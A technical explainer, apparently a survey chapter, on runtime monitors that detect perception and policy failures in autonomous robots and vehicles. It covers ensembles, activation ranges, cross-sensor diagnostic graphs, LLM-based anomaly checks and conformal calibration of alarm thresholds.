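Several networks trained on the same data from different random starting points tend to agree on familiar inputs and differ on strange ones. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, average the probabilities of M networks to get p̄ and measure disagreement as

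D = KL(p₁ ‖ p̄) + … + KL(p_M ‖ p̄),

where KL(p ‖ q), the sum of p_k log(p_k / q_k) over the classes, measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. Suppose one network gives "person" 90% and another gives it 10%. The average is 50% and D is 0.74. If both networks give 50%, the average is the same but D is zero. Disagreement can therefore separate an input the networks have not learned to handle from one that is ambiguous in itself.

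Lakshminarayanan and colleagues use five networks by default, which takes five times the computing and memory of one. The extra networks also improve perception. On a large image-classification test, averaging five reduced the error rate from 22.2% to 19.1%. But networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake. When an ensemble trained on handwritten digits was shown letters, its networks agreed most strongly on the letter "I", which looks like a 1. An ensemble is worth using on a robot with spare computing power, and for outputs such as distance, which have no class probabilities. For those outputs, the score is the spread of the networks' estimates. A fleet operator can also run an ensemble on a server over recorded images, where the tenth-of-a-second limit does not apply.

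*Reconstruction error* comes from a network, often an autoencoder, that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds it. If x̂ is the rebuilt image, the score is

r = ‖x − x̂‖²,

the sum of the squared differences between pixels. Engineers train the autoencoder on normal images only, in the expectation that it will rebuild abnormal ones badly. Hendrycks and Gimpel attached a reconstruction component to their classifier and beat softmax confidence on some tasks but not all. Schotschneider and colleagues list later versions, including one for a depth-estimation network that was designed to notice fog and rain.

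Reconstruction has to run the rebuilding network on every frame, so it takes much more computation than the energy score. Its score may also be misleading, because a small pedestrian adds little to the pixel errors summed over the whole image, harmless fine detail such as leaves can add a lot, and dense fog may score low because it is plain and easy to rebuild. Reconstruction is most useful when engineers have only normal images and expect visible faults such as dirt on the lens, since a map of the pixel errors also shows where the fault is.

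The seventh family records which values each neuron takes in normal operation. Some versions store only which neurons are on or off. Schotschneider and colleagues describe a 2019 monitor by Henzinger and others that stores the lowest value l_i and highest value u_i of each neuron during training. It raises an alarm if

z_i < l_i or z_i > u_i for any neuron i.

That takes two stored numbers and two comparisons per neuron. The monitor that checked runway detections in the landing study was of this kind.

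This simplicity has two drawbacks. With 500 independent neurons, each of which leaves its range on one normal frame in 10,000, about 5% of normal frames would raise an alarm. The ranges also form a box that can include combinations of values that never occurred in training. If two neurons produced values near (0, 0) and (10, 10) in training, the box also accepts (0, 10). Using several smaller boxes reduces this problem. Wu and colleagues took that approach in 2024 for object detectors on driving images, and Schotschneider and colleagues report strong results with minimal extra computing. Activation ranges suit small onboard computers. They also help engineers explain an alarm by showing which neuron left its range.

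### Objects with no box

Most of these scores were designed for classifiers, which give one answer per image. An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence. A monitor can score each box, which helps catch wrong classes and false objects. But a pedestrian the detector misses has no box, so the monitor has no confidence to check or box features to compare. If the street is otherwise empty, the detector returns an empty list, which is also the correct output when nobody is there.

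A monitor could also examine the weak candidates that detectors usually discard. However, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) point out in *TRIM* that a missed object may leave no candidate at all.

A monitor can instead score the whole frame, but confidence can then be misleading. Yatbaz and colleagues tested a laser-based detector on 6,019 frames of driving data. They counted a frame as an error if the detector missed any road user in a corridor reaching 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to each side, which happened in 15% of frames. A score based on the most confident box in the frame had an AUROC of 43.6%, worse than guessing, probably because frames with a missed object tend to contain more objects, so at least one often gets a very confident box. Nearest-neighbour distance, using features from the whole frame, reached 61.7%.

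Results were even weaker on camera images. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, tried to identify images in which a detector had missed a person. On ordinary photographs, nearest-neighbour distance had an AUROC of 54.3%, and two other feature-based scores reached 52.5% and 53.3%. These scores measure how unusual an image is, which hardly helped because the photographs in which the detector missed people were not unusual.

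*Segmentation* networks, which assign a class to every pixel, avoid part of the problem. A missed person still occupies pixels that the network has labelled as road or wall, and a monitor can compute confidence or energy for each of them. However, it is difficult to turn two million pixel scores into one alarm. A distant person might cover 20 by 50 pixels in an image of 1,920 by 1,080. If the scores of those 1,000 pixels rise from 0.05 to 0.9, the average over the image rises by only 0.0004. It is better to look for a connected patch of high scores, especially on the robot's planned path, while ignoring the thin lines of uncertainty that normally appear along the edges of objects. This method still misses the person if the network confidently labels them as road, because their pixels then form no patch of high scores.

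### Monitors that learn to predict errors

Engineers can also train a second model to predict when the perception network is wrong. It takes the network's features as input and outputs the probability of an error. To get training examples of success and failure, engineers run the trained perception network on images with known answers and compare its outputs with those answers.

Developers of a monitor must decide what to count as a failure of the perception network. *LFA* (2026) labels a frame as an error if any real object lacks a sufficiently overlapping box of the same class. Earlier monitors predicted the frame's average precision, but that figure averages over classes and can hide a single missed object. Each new release of the perception network needs new labels and probably a new monitor. The labeled images are best drawn from those the perception network did not train on, since it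 makes fewer errors on images it has already seen.

TRIM, Yatbaz and colleagues' monitor, learns from frames labelled in this way. The best version works in three steps:

1. It reads 384 channels, each a map of one learned pattern, from two early stages of the detector. For each channel it computes the average, the standard deviation, the maximum, and the 5th and 95th percentiles, which gives 1,920 numbers per frame.
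2. It combines the numbers from four frames, covering 1.5 seconds.
3. A small network turns them into the probability that the detector has missed something in the latest frame.

The AUROC was 70.4%, compared with 68.6% when the monitor used one frame at a time. Adding a later stage of the detector made the result worse. The small network takes 0.16 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, and computing the statistics takes less than a millisecond on a graphics card.

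The main drawback is false alarms. When TRIM was set to catch 80% of the frames with a missed object, it also flagged 50% of the good frames, and when set to catch 95%, it flagged 76%. At the 80% setting, 1,000 frames would produce about 122 correct alarms and 425 false ones. Yatbaz and colleagues recommend combining the score with other evidence. The label counts a box more than three metres out of place as a miss, and it does not identify which object the detector missed, so the alarm cannot show a planner where to be careful.

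Zimmermann and colleagues add a second view of the image. Their monitor compares the features of a camera-based detector with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision network that learned from unlabelled images. Two small networks convert the two sets of features into lists of 64 numbers, a and b, and the monitor computes their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

Training pushes the similarity up when the detector has found every person and down when it has missed one. The AUROC on ordinary photographs was 92.9%. The detector found 84.5% of people in the images the monitor accepted, compared with 64.3% in all images. The monitor raises this rate only by rejecting images, so the detector finds no more people than before. The monitor also has to run DINO alongside the detector, which adds substantial computing. Zimmermann and colleagues did not measure the delay, but suggest checking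 only every few frames of a video.

Labels can take less work to produce if engineers create the failures themselves. In *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024) start with clear images of road signs and add haze and blur at several strengths. For haze of strength ε and colour C, each pixel x becomes (1 − ε)x + εC. Five strengths of each effect give 25 versions of the dataset. They measure the sign classifier's accuracy on each version and label all its images "normal driving" if accuracy is above 70%, "reduced speed" if it is between 40% and 70%, and "handover or stop" if it is below 40%. The monitor then learns to predict the label from an image. This ties the alarm to a fallback, but the label reflects the classifier's accuracy under those conditions, not whether it classified that particular image correctly. In a version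 with 60% accuracy, every image is labelled "reduced speed", even though the classifier got most of them right.

Because these monitors also learn from examples, they can fail on inputs unlike those examples. Zimmermann and colleagues tried to make an alarm the default in such cases. Their monitor requires a similarity of 0.843 between two lists of 64 numbers to accept an image, and two random lists usually score within about 0.1 or 0.2 of zero. But trained networks do not produce random numbers for unfamiliar inputs, and the safeguard worked only partly. On six kinds of unfamiliar image, including cartoons, sketches and bad weather, the monitor's average AUROC fell to 80.3%. The detector found 34.2% of people in the images the monitor accepted, against 29.1% without a monitor. Nearest-neighbour distance, which needed no examples of failure, reached 32.8% and did better than the trained monitor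 on sketches and handmade objects.

A learned predictor is worth building when engineers have many labelled examples of their own network's failures and want to catch misses in ordinary scenes. Engineers can use feature distance alongside it to check for unforeseen conditions, but neither score can distinguish two scenes that produce identical features.

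## Checks against other sensors, earlier outputs and task progress

Most of the scores in the previous section come from the perception network itself. A monitor can also use evidence from elsewhere, such as a second sensor, the last few seconds of output, general knowledge of what streets look like, or the robot's progress through its task.

This evidence helps less the more often it is wrong at the same time as the network. Suppose a camera detector and a laser detector each miss one pedestrian in 100. If the misses are independent, both detectors miss the same person one time in 10,000, and comparing them exposes nearly every error. If half of the camera's misses have a cause that also defeats the laser, such as heavy rain, both miss about one person in 200, and the comparison can catch only half of the camera's misses. If the example fleet's hazardous misperceptions followed this pattern,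 about 50 of the 100 that occur in 100 days would raise no alarm, however good the comparison software was.

### Comparing sensors

A basic comparison needs very little code. Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020), in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, check a camera detector against one that uses lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances. Their rule projects each lidar box onto the camera image and counts the boxes that no camera box overlaps. The researchers examined 50 flagged samples from recorded driving data and found a real error in 49. They did not check the unflagged samples, so the detection rate is unknown. The rule also cannot show which detector is wrong, and it does not count objects that only the camera finds.

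In *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022) combine several comparisons to work out which component is at fault. They draw a *diagnostic graph*, which links each test to the faults that could make it fail, and look for the set of faults that best explains the results. Their smallest example has three modules: a lidar detector, a camera detector and a fusion module that merges the two lists of obstacles. One test compares the lidar list with the camera list, and another compares the camera list with the merged list. Suppose a test fails whenever either of its lists is wrong, and the merged list can be right even if an input is wrong. If only the first test fails, a fault in the lidar detector best explains the results, because the second test shows that the camera and merged lists are right.

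| Wrong lists | Lidar–camera test | Camera–merged test |
|---|---|---|
| None | pass | pass |
| Lidar only | fail | pass |
| Merged only | pass | fail |
| Camera only | fail | fail |
| Any two, or all three | fail | fail |

If at most one list is wrong, the test results show which one. When both tests fail, the fault must be in the camera list, because it is the only one that both tests use. But if two or more lists may be wrong at once, a double failure has five possible explanations, and the monitor cannot determine which is correct.

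Real tests are weaker than this, because two wrong lists can agree. If both detectors miss a pedestrian, the merged list will almost certainly lack the pedestrian too, and both tests pass, just as they would on an empty street. Antonante and colleagues give conditions for identifying faults when each test compares two outputs and may pass if both are wrong. They take the result from earlier work on processors that test one another. To identify any κ simultaneous faults among N outputs, the system needs

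N ≥ 2κ + 1,

so that correct outputs always outnumber wrong ones. Each output must also take part in at least κ tests, and the tests must be well spread across the outputs. Identifying two faults at once therefore takes at least five outputs.

The researchers tried the method in a driving simulator on Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. Camera, lidar and radar each had their own detector, and a fusion module merged the results. For each of the six pairs of outputs, three tests checked whether the number of obstacles differed, whether any matched obstacles were at least 2.5 metres apart, and whether any matched obstacles had different classes. In theory, these 18 tests can identify up to five simultaneous faults if every test is perfect. The number drops to three if a test may pass when everything it checks is wrong, and to zero if it may pass when anything is wrong.

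The best version learned from labelled examples how reliable each test was, then computed the most probable set of faults in under a millisecond. It was right about whether a given fault was present 93.3% of the time, but this figure is inflated because most faults are absent most of the time. The method identified only about 67% of the faults that occurred, and a crude rule that always attributed the fault to the less trusted sensor scored 92.4%. When the task was only to detect whether anything was wrong, raising an alarm whenever any test failed was right 89% of the time, compared with 77% for the more elaborate method, which can dismiss a failed test as a false alarm. An operator who only needs to know when to slow the robot down could therefore use the simple alarm rule, while identifying the fault matters more to the engineers who have to repair it.

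In another simulation, a deer crossed the road ahead of the car. The radar found the deer and the camera did not, so the monitor raised an alarm 7.2 seconds before the collision, when the car needed 1.4 seconds to stop. The deer then left the radar's field of view. The camera and lidar detectors both missed it, so their lists agreed and the alarm stopped until the radar found the deer again. If the car had resumed normal driving when the alarm stopped, it would have continued towards the deer. Detectors that use different sensors can still miss the same objects, especially if they learned from similar examples. Antonante and colleagues suggest that the test could predict where the deer had gone, since an object that leaves one sensor's view has probably not disappeared.

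### Consistency over time

The same reasoning gives a check that needs only one sensor. Kang and colleagues match boxes between video frames and allow each object at most one appearance or disappearance within a chosen period. A car that disappears for one frame and then returns breaks the rule, and so does one that appears only for an instant. In night-time street video, 48 of 50 flagged gaps and 44 of 50 flagged brief appearances contained a real detector error. Some errors involved boxes with confidence at about the 94th percentile, which a monitor that flags only low-confidence boxes would have accepted.

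The rule can also supply the missing box, because the frames on either side show roughly where it should be. Retraining the detector on 1,000 frames corrected in this way, 750 of which had broken the rule, raised its average precision on the street video from 34.4% to 49.9% without any human labelling.

The rule gives a late warning. If a detector running at ten frames a second misses a pedestrian in one frame, the monitor can identify the gap only when the pedestrian reappears a tenth of a second later, and by then the detector has recovered. The alarm is still a useful sign that the detector is unreliable on that pedestrian. Raising it as soon as an object disappears would be faster, but would cause a false alarm whenever someone stepped behind a van. The check also needs frequent images, so Kang and colleagues could not use it on driving data sampled twice a second.

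Checks that compare current outputs with earlier ones rely on the same camera, network and viewpoint as the system they monitor, so they miss errors that stay the same. When the detector never finds a pedestrian, there is no earlier box to compare with. If a camera has slipped on its mounting and every obstacle appears a metre too far away, the estimates are still consistent over time. Adding tests over time to the diagnostic graph for Apollo raised the graph's overall accuracy only from 93.3% to 93.6%.

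### Familiar objects in misleading places

Perception can identify every object correctly and still lead the robot to act wrongly. Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*, describe Tesla cars that reacted to unlit traffic lights on the back of a truck and to a picture of a stop sign on a billboard. They call these *semantic anomalies*, unusual combinations of individually familiar things. A second sensor is little help with the truck, because the traffic lights really are there. A feature-distance score may also be normal, since trucks and traffic lights are both common in the training data.

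The monitor uses a large language model, on the assumption that its training text contains the relevant common sense. Twice a second, an object detector turns the camera image into a list of short descriptions, such as "traffic light on a truck". The language model receives this list with a description of the driving task and reasons step by step about whether anything in the scene could confuse the car.

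In simulated driving, the monitor caught 46 of 50 anomalies (92%) and raised false alarms on 22% of normal observations. Mahalanobis distance caught 48% at a similar false-alarm rate. The counting method favours the monitors, because a single alert while an anomaly was in view counted as a catch. A monitor that raised independent random alarms on 22% of observations would catch 71% of anomalies that stayed in view for five observations.

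Most of the mistakes came from the object detector. Given correct scene descriptions, the language model caught all 50 anomalies and its false-alarm rate fell to 8%. But the model never receives the image, so it cannot detect a pedestrian missing from the description. In a separate test on ordinary scenes, it caught only 9% of the object detector's errors, while a score based on the network's uncertainty caught 80%, both with many false alarms. A language model can therefore supplement the scores in the previous section but not replace them.

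An anomaly may also be harmless. *Hazard or Anomaly?* (2026) gives the example of a first responder who mistakes a red costume for blood and overlooks a real hazard nearby. The paper tests whether *vision-language models*, which take images as well as text, can distinguish hazards from harmless anomalies.

### A fast detector and a slow reasoner

A model that can judge whether an anomaly matters may take too long to answer. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, warns that the time spent on diagnosis may cause the very collision the diagnosis is meant to prevent. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, deal with this by using two models. The fast one converts descriptions of scenes from normal operation into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and stores them. For a new scene with embedding e, the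 score uses the cosine similarity defined earlier:

s = −max over i of cos(eᵢ, e),

which is high when even the most similar stored scene is quite different. If the score exceeds the level that 95% of normal scenes stay below, the robot asks a large language model whether the anomaly is dangerous and which prepared response to use.

The robot must keep those responses possible while it waits. The planner builds on the fallback planner described earlier, which always kept one escape plan available. It now computes a plan for each response and makes all the plans share their first K steps, where K covers the longest expected wait. In simulation, this made a delivery drone slow down and descend while the large model worked. The drone reached the landing area the model chose in all 500 flights, compared with 23% of flights with the earlier planner, which did not allow for the wait.

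The simulation assumed an answer within 1.5 seconds. The researchers also measured how long each part took on real hardware. The distances below assume the simulated drone's average speed of 2.5 m/s.

| Part | Average time | Distance flown |
|---|---|---|
| Object detector | 0.025 s | 6 cm |
| Small embedding model | 0.028 s | 7 cm |
| Larger embedding model | 0.32 s | 80 cm |
| GPT-3.5, over the internet | 3.1 s | 8 m |
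| GPT-4, over the internet | 18.9 s | 47 m |

The object detector and the small embedding model together run well within the 100 milliseconds between frames at ten frames a second. Both large models took longer than the assumed 1.5 seconds, so the perfect simulated result would not hold with them unless the planner allowed for a longer wait. The researchers also demonstrated the system on a real drone using GPT-3.5. The drone diverted when another drone occupied its landing spot, and landed as planned when the only new object was a keyboard on the ground.

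The fast detector's performance depends on which scenes are stored. In a driving simulation, a version that compared images directly caught 86% of anomalies, with false alarms on 5% of normal observations. When the stored scenes came only from routes without anomalies, false alarms on the remaining routes rose to 57%, because ordinary streets there looked different from the stored scenes. A delivery fleet entering a new district would have the same problem. Comparing text descriptions avoids much of it because the descriptions leave out most of a street's appearance. With the larger embedding model, that version caught 95% of anomalies at the same 5% false-alarm rate, but the researchers gave it perfect object labels.

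More recent systems handle the delay in different ways. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) applies the same division of work to an autonomous ship, which holds a safe manoeuvre until a person takes over. In a small test with artificially edited images, its anomaly check caught every hazard and raised false alarms on about 4% of normal images. It completed a check every one to two seconds, including the time to query a model over the internet. That may be fast enough for a ship, but a car at 15 m/s would travel 15 to 30 metres between checks. FORTRESS, described earlier, avoids most of the wait by reasoning in advance.

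### Policies that turn images into actions

Some robots have no separate perception output to check. In a *learned policy*, a single network takes camera images and produces movements. *Vision-language-action* (VLA) models are policies that also take a written instruction. These policies don't produce a list of obstacles to compare with a lidar's, so a monitor has to examine the robot's actions and their effects. Checking the scene alone can miss failures. When Elhafsi and colleagues tested their language model on a simulated robot arm, it flagged 86% of objects chosen to confuse the policy. But the arm failed about 30% of the time even without such objects, often by reaching for empty parts of the table.

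*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) presents Sentinel, a monitor that runs two checks at the same time. One tests for erratic behaviour by comparing the policy's successive predictions where they overlap. The policy predicts a series of actions, carries out the first few and then predicts again. If it predicts 16 actions and carries out eight, the old and new predictions overlap for eight steps. A working policy might pass an obstacle on the left or the right, but it should not keep switching between them.

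Single predictions can differ by chance, so Sentinel draws many samples each time and measures the statistical distance D between the old and new sets. It then adds up the distances since the task began:

η = D₁ + D₂ + … + D_j.

The monitor raises an alarm when the running total, η, exceeds a threshold set from successful runs. This total can reveal slight but persistent jitter that no single comparison would.

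A robot can also fail without behaving erratically, for example by standing still or putting an object in the wrong place. Sentinel's other check uses a vision-language model to detect such failures from the video so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit. The model, GPT-4o, took 14 seconds on average to reply. Agia and colleagues consider this acceptable because a lack of progress rarely needs an urgent response. That is reasonable for a robot arm at a table, but a delivery robot that has stopped halfway across a road would need a faster response.

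Sentinel detected over 97% of failures in simulated and real tasks, and 18% more than either check alone. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) also covers these tasks, which included closing a box and covering an object in simulation, and tucking in a chair with a real robot. The consistency check relies on the policy's own predictions, so it misses mistakes the policy makes consistently. The vision-language model judges the result independently, but it uses the robot's own camera images, so neither check has a separate view if the lens is dirty.

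Sentinel needs only successful runs to set its threshold. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, train a monitor on failed runs as well. Recording that a run failed is easy, but marking the moment it went wrong takes an expert. If a robot grasps a carrot correctly and then drops it beside the bowl, labelling the whole run as a failure teaches the monitor that the good grasp was bad. The researchers instead train a small network to give every moment a failure score, using pairs of failed and successful runs. The main training penalty is

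max(0, m − a + b),

where a is the highest score in the failed run, b is the highest score in the successful run and m is a chosen margin. The penalty disappears once a exceeds b by at least m, so the network is free to find the telling moment for itself. Another penalty encourages scores to stay higher after their sharpest rise than before it.

The researchers tested their monitor with three VLA models on two sets of simulated tasks and a real xArm 6 robot arm. On one simulated set, where the OpenVLA model succeeded 51% of the time, they compared older monitors by balanced accuracy. This is the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes passed, so guessing scores 50%. The policy's uncertainty about its own actions scored about 51%, Sentinel's consistency check 66.5% and nearest-neighbour distance 75.8%. The score for nearest-neighbour distance fell to 63.9% on tasks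 that were not in the monitors' training data.

The new monitor beat the strongest earlier trained monitor by up to 11.7 percentage points. It was also 13.1 points more accurate than a vision-language model and ran over 2,000 times faster. It is fast because it reads features that the policy has already computed, but this also means it can't detect anything those features fail to capture.

Other fast monitors follow the task from outside the policy. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* describes RC-NF, which learns from successful demonstrations how the robot and the relevant objects normally move during a task. It flags departures from those movements in under 100 milliseconds, and the robot can then return to an earlier state or replan. RC-NF can detect a dropped cup even if the drop does not show up in the policy's features, but it needs a reliable way to track the cup.

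### Reading gauges with Spot

In *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection*, Ho, Ginting and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor on Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot. Spot's task was to point a movable camera at gauges and obtain accurate readings, as in an industrial inspection. A person controlled the camera in these tests, so the monitor's only input was the video.

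The monitor uses *world models*, networks that predict what the camera will show next. One learned from 14 videos of successful readings, and the other from 14 videos of known failures, such as a partly hidden gauge or one viewed at too steep an angle. Each model compares its prediction with the next frame in compressed form, and a large error means the video is unlike its training examples. The monitor then classifies the video by which model it fits:

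- If it fits only the success model, the reading is good.
- If it fits only the failure model, the problem is a known one, and the robot plans to visit the gauge again later.
- If it fits neither model, the video is an anomaly, for example because of glare or blur. The robot may zoom in and try again.

The researchers collected the videos in an office and at an industrial site over one month. With the threshold that gave the best balance, the monitor correctly classified 41 of 45 successes, 34 of 37 known failures and 48 of 53 anomalies, or about 91% of each. With a higher threshold, it correctly classified only 76% to 89% of each group, but they report that it decided 1.8 to 3.5 seconds earlier on average than a human observer.

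When the researchers ran the system live on Spot, one classification took about three minutes. Most of that was network delay, because the models ran on a remote computer. The robot could wait, since it was standing in front of a gauge. The models are small enough that they could probably run on board, which a more urgent task would require.

The monitor and the gauge reading depend on the same camera. If the camera is centred on the wrong gauge, the video may look exactly like a successful reading. Catching that error requires information from outside the video, such as a map of the gauges or a wired pressure sensor on the same pipe.

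## Setting the alarm threshold

Engineers usually choose a monitor's threshold by hand, according to *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026). A value that looked sensible on test recordings may then produce anywhere from ten to ten thousand alarms a day. In *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026) start with an operator's question of how often a threshold will flag a normal observation by mistake. They answer it with *conformal calibration*, which ranks scores from *nominal data*, meaning data from conditions in which the robot is meant to work and works correctly.

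### Ranking nominal scores

The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose the false-alarm rate to tolerate, α.
2. Run the monitor on n nominal inputs that played no part in training it or the perception network, and record the n scores.
3. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up.
4. In operation, raise an alarm when a new score exceeds the threshold.

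With 99 scores and α = 5%, k is 95, so the threshold is the 95th smallest score.

The proof that this works needs one assumption. Data are *exchangeable* if every ordering of them is equally likely, as with independent draws from one distribution. Suppose a new nominal input is exchangeable with the n calibration inputs, and no two scores are equal. The new score's rank among all n + 1 scores is then equally likely to be any number from 1 to n + 1. It exceeds the threshold only if at least k calibration scores lie below it, which means a rank of k + 1 or higher. There are n + 1 − k such ranks, so

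P(false alarm) = (n + 1 − k) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

because k is at least (n + 1)(1 − α). In the example this is 5/100. Ties can only lower the probability.

The proof does not depend on the quality of the score. A monitor that produced random numbers would meet the same 5% limit on false alarms, but it would catch only about 5% of failures.

The lowest false-alarm rate that n scores can enforce is 1/(n + 1). With 18 scores and α = 5%, the formula sets the threshold at the 19th smallest score, but there are only 18, so no finite threshold works. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), a failure detector for robots, omits the correction that turns n into n + 1 and therefore treats its false-alarm level as approximate.

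The limit on false alarms is also an average over all the calibration sets a team might have collected. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) point out in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that it may not hold for the one set a team has. If the scores in that set happen to be low, the threshold is too low for every later input. With 99 independent scores and a target of 5%, nearly one team in ten would have a true false-alarm rate above 8%.

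### Similar frames and changing weather

Robot data are rarely exchangeable. If a team takes its 99 scores from ten seconds of video on one sunny street, the scores will be close together, and a frame from another street may well exceed them all. Sampling from many different scenes helps, as Luo, Zhao and colleagues explain in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (2021). They rank dangerous scenes instead of nominal ones, which limits misses instead of false alarms, but the same reasoning applies. Each new scene can be exchangeable with the calibration set even if the new scenes resemble one another. The limit then holds for each scene separately, although errors may still cluster. Luo and colleagues found little clustering in two driving datasets, but note that the guarantee should reassure an individual driver more than a company with a large fleet.

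Sampling cannot correct for changes in conditions after calibration, which are what a drift monitor is meant to detect. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), a study of a two-armed robot, warns that the guarantee no longer strictly holds when hardware wears, sensors drift or the surroundings change.

Martinez Gil, O'Donncha and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring*, use a limit that allows for such changes by adding a penalty:

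P(false alarm) ≤ α + (w₁d₁ + … + w_n d_n) / (w₁ + … + w_n + 1).

Here w_i is the weight, from 0 to 1, that the method gives to calibration score i, and d_i measures how much the distribution of the whole sequence would change if that score and the new one swapped places. Every d_i is zero for exchangeable data. Giving more weight to scores from similar conditions keeps the penalty small, but nobody knows the d_i in advance. The method also takes its calibration scores from recent operation, which should ideally be free of anomalies. If a lens gets dirtier over several weeks, the rising scores it causes enter the calibration set and raise the threshold.

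### Adaptive thresholds

*Adaptive conformal prediction* drops the assumption of exchangeability and corrects the threshold after each outcome. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced it for prediction intervals. For a monitor, it replaces the fixed α in the ranking step with a working value α_t and updates it by

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − e_t),

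where e_t is 1 after a false alarm and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. A false alarm lowers α_t, which raises the threshold. Each step without one lowers the threshold slightly.

After T steps, the average error rate differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ),

whatever the data do. This holds because α_t cannot go far outside the range from 0 to 1. Below 0 the threshold becomes infinite, so false alarms stop and α_t climbs again. With α = 10% and γ = 0.005, the difference is at most 181/T. At ten frames a second, it takes half an hour for this limit to fall to one percentage point.

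An infinite threshold also stops true alarms. If the example fleet used the same γ with α = 0.1%, one false alarm would lower α_t from 0.001 to about −0.004. Each quiet frame adds back only 0.000005, so that robot's monitor could not raise any alarm for 80 seconds. A step size ten times smaller would avoid this after a single false alarm but would adapt ten times more slowly.

The guarantee covers only the long-run average. A monitor with no false alarms for nine days and ten times the target number on the tenth would satisfy it. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives limits for shorter periods. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, show that with a constant step size the threshold keeps moving even when conditions are stable. They also prove that holding the long-run average very close to its target makes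 the error rate at any given moment less accurate.

The biggest obstacle for robots is getting feedback. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) notes that the update depends only on the record of right and wrong outcomes, but a robot seldom learns whether an alarm was false. If its software counts every alarm as false, then in thick fog it will raise the threshold until only one frame in 1,000 triggers an alarm, no matter how many people the detector is missing.

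### The racing-car study

*Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta et al., 2025) tested adaptive thresholds in two simulations. In one, a small model racing car (an F1Tenth) used 21 laser rays to drive around a square of corridors 1.5 metres wide. In the other, a race car shared a two-lane track with other vehicles. The monitor predicted the car's path five steps ahead and calculated its margin, the smallest predicted distance to an obstacle minus a required distance. It raised an alarm if the margin was below a buffer. Five steps later the true margin was known, and the adaptive method used it to adjust the buffer.

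The researchers also tried retraining. The monitor saved the cases it had predicted badly, trained additional path predictors on them, and switched to whichever predictor suited the current conditions. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of required-distance violations the monitor caught, and the second is the share of alarms that were correct.

| Conditions | Fixed buffer | Adaptive | Adaptive with retraining |
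|---|---|---|---|
| F1Tenth, as in training | 66% / 68% | 90% / 56% | not tested |
| F1Tenth, five rays missing | 56% / 85% | 56% / 92% | 94% / 76% |
| F1Tenth, noisy rays | 90% / 79% | 96% / 61% | 98% / 79% |
| Race car, up to five other vehicles | 90% / 67% | 97% / 54% | 98% / 59% |

The adaptive buffer usually caught more violations than the fixed one but also raised more false alarms. With five rays missing, however, it caught no more than the fixed buffer, and it took retraining to improve detection. The adaptive buffer's long-run error rate still stayed within the proven limits, but that guarantee applies to the average over all steps, and a 10% error allowance leaves plenty of room for mistakes in the few steps before a collision.

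Lin and colleagues assume that the monitor has error-free data on the map, the car's state and the position of every obstacle. This separates monitoring from perception, but a delivery robot would have to compute its "true" margin from its own detections. If the detector misses a pedestrian, both the prediction and the later check omit that pedestrian, and the method records a success.

### False alarms across the example fleet

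A low false-alarm rate per frame can still produce many false alarms a day. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) uses a rate of 0.1% for industrial data sampled every ten seconds, which gives a false alarm about every three hours. The example fleet's cameras sample a hundred times as often, so at the same rate each robot would have a false alarm every 100 seconds on average. The fleet would have 36,000 false alarms a day across its 36 million frames.

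A more practical target is one false alarm per robot per day, or 100 a day for the fleet. Each robot records 360,000 frames a day, so the false alarm rate per frame must be about 2.8 in a million. A threshold set from n calibration scores cannot guarantee a rate below 1/(n + 1), so calibration needs about 360,000 independent frames. One robot records that many in a day, but most are nearly identical. If frames had to be ten minutes apart to count as independent, the whole fleet would collect only 6,000 a day. Calibration would then take 60 days, and the season would have changed by the end.

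Calibrating on longer periods is much easier. The team can score each nominal robot-hour by the highest score among its 36,000 frames. With 99 robot-hours and α = 10%, the threshold is the 90th smallest hourly maximum, and on average at most one nominal hour in ten will contain a false alarm. That is close to the same target of one false alarm per ten-hour day. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) also calibrates this way, but on whole runs. With 19 successful runs and α = 5%, its threshold is the largest of the 19 maxima. The calibration hours or runs must still be exchangeable with those in deployment, so 99 robot-hours from one sunny morning would not be suitable for setting a winter threshold.

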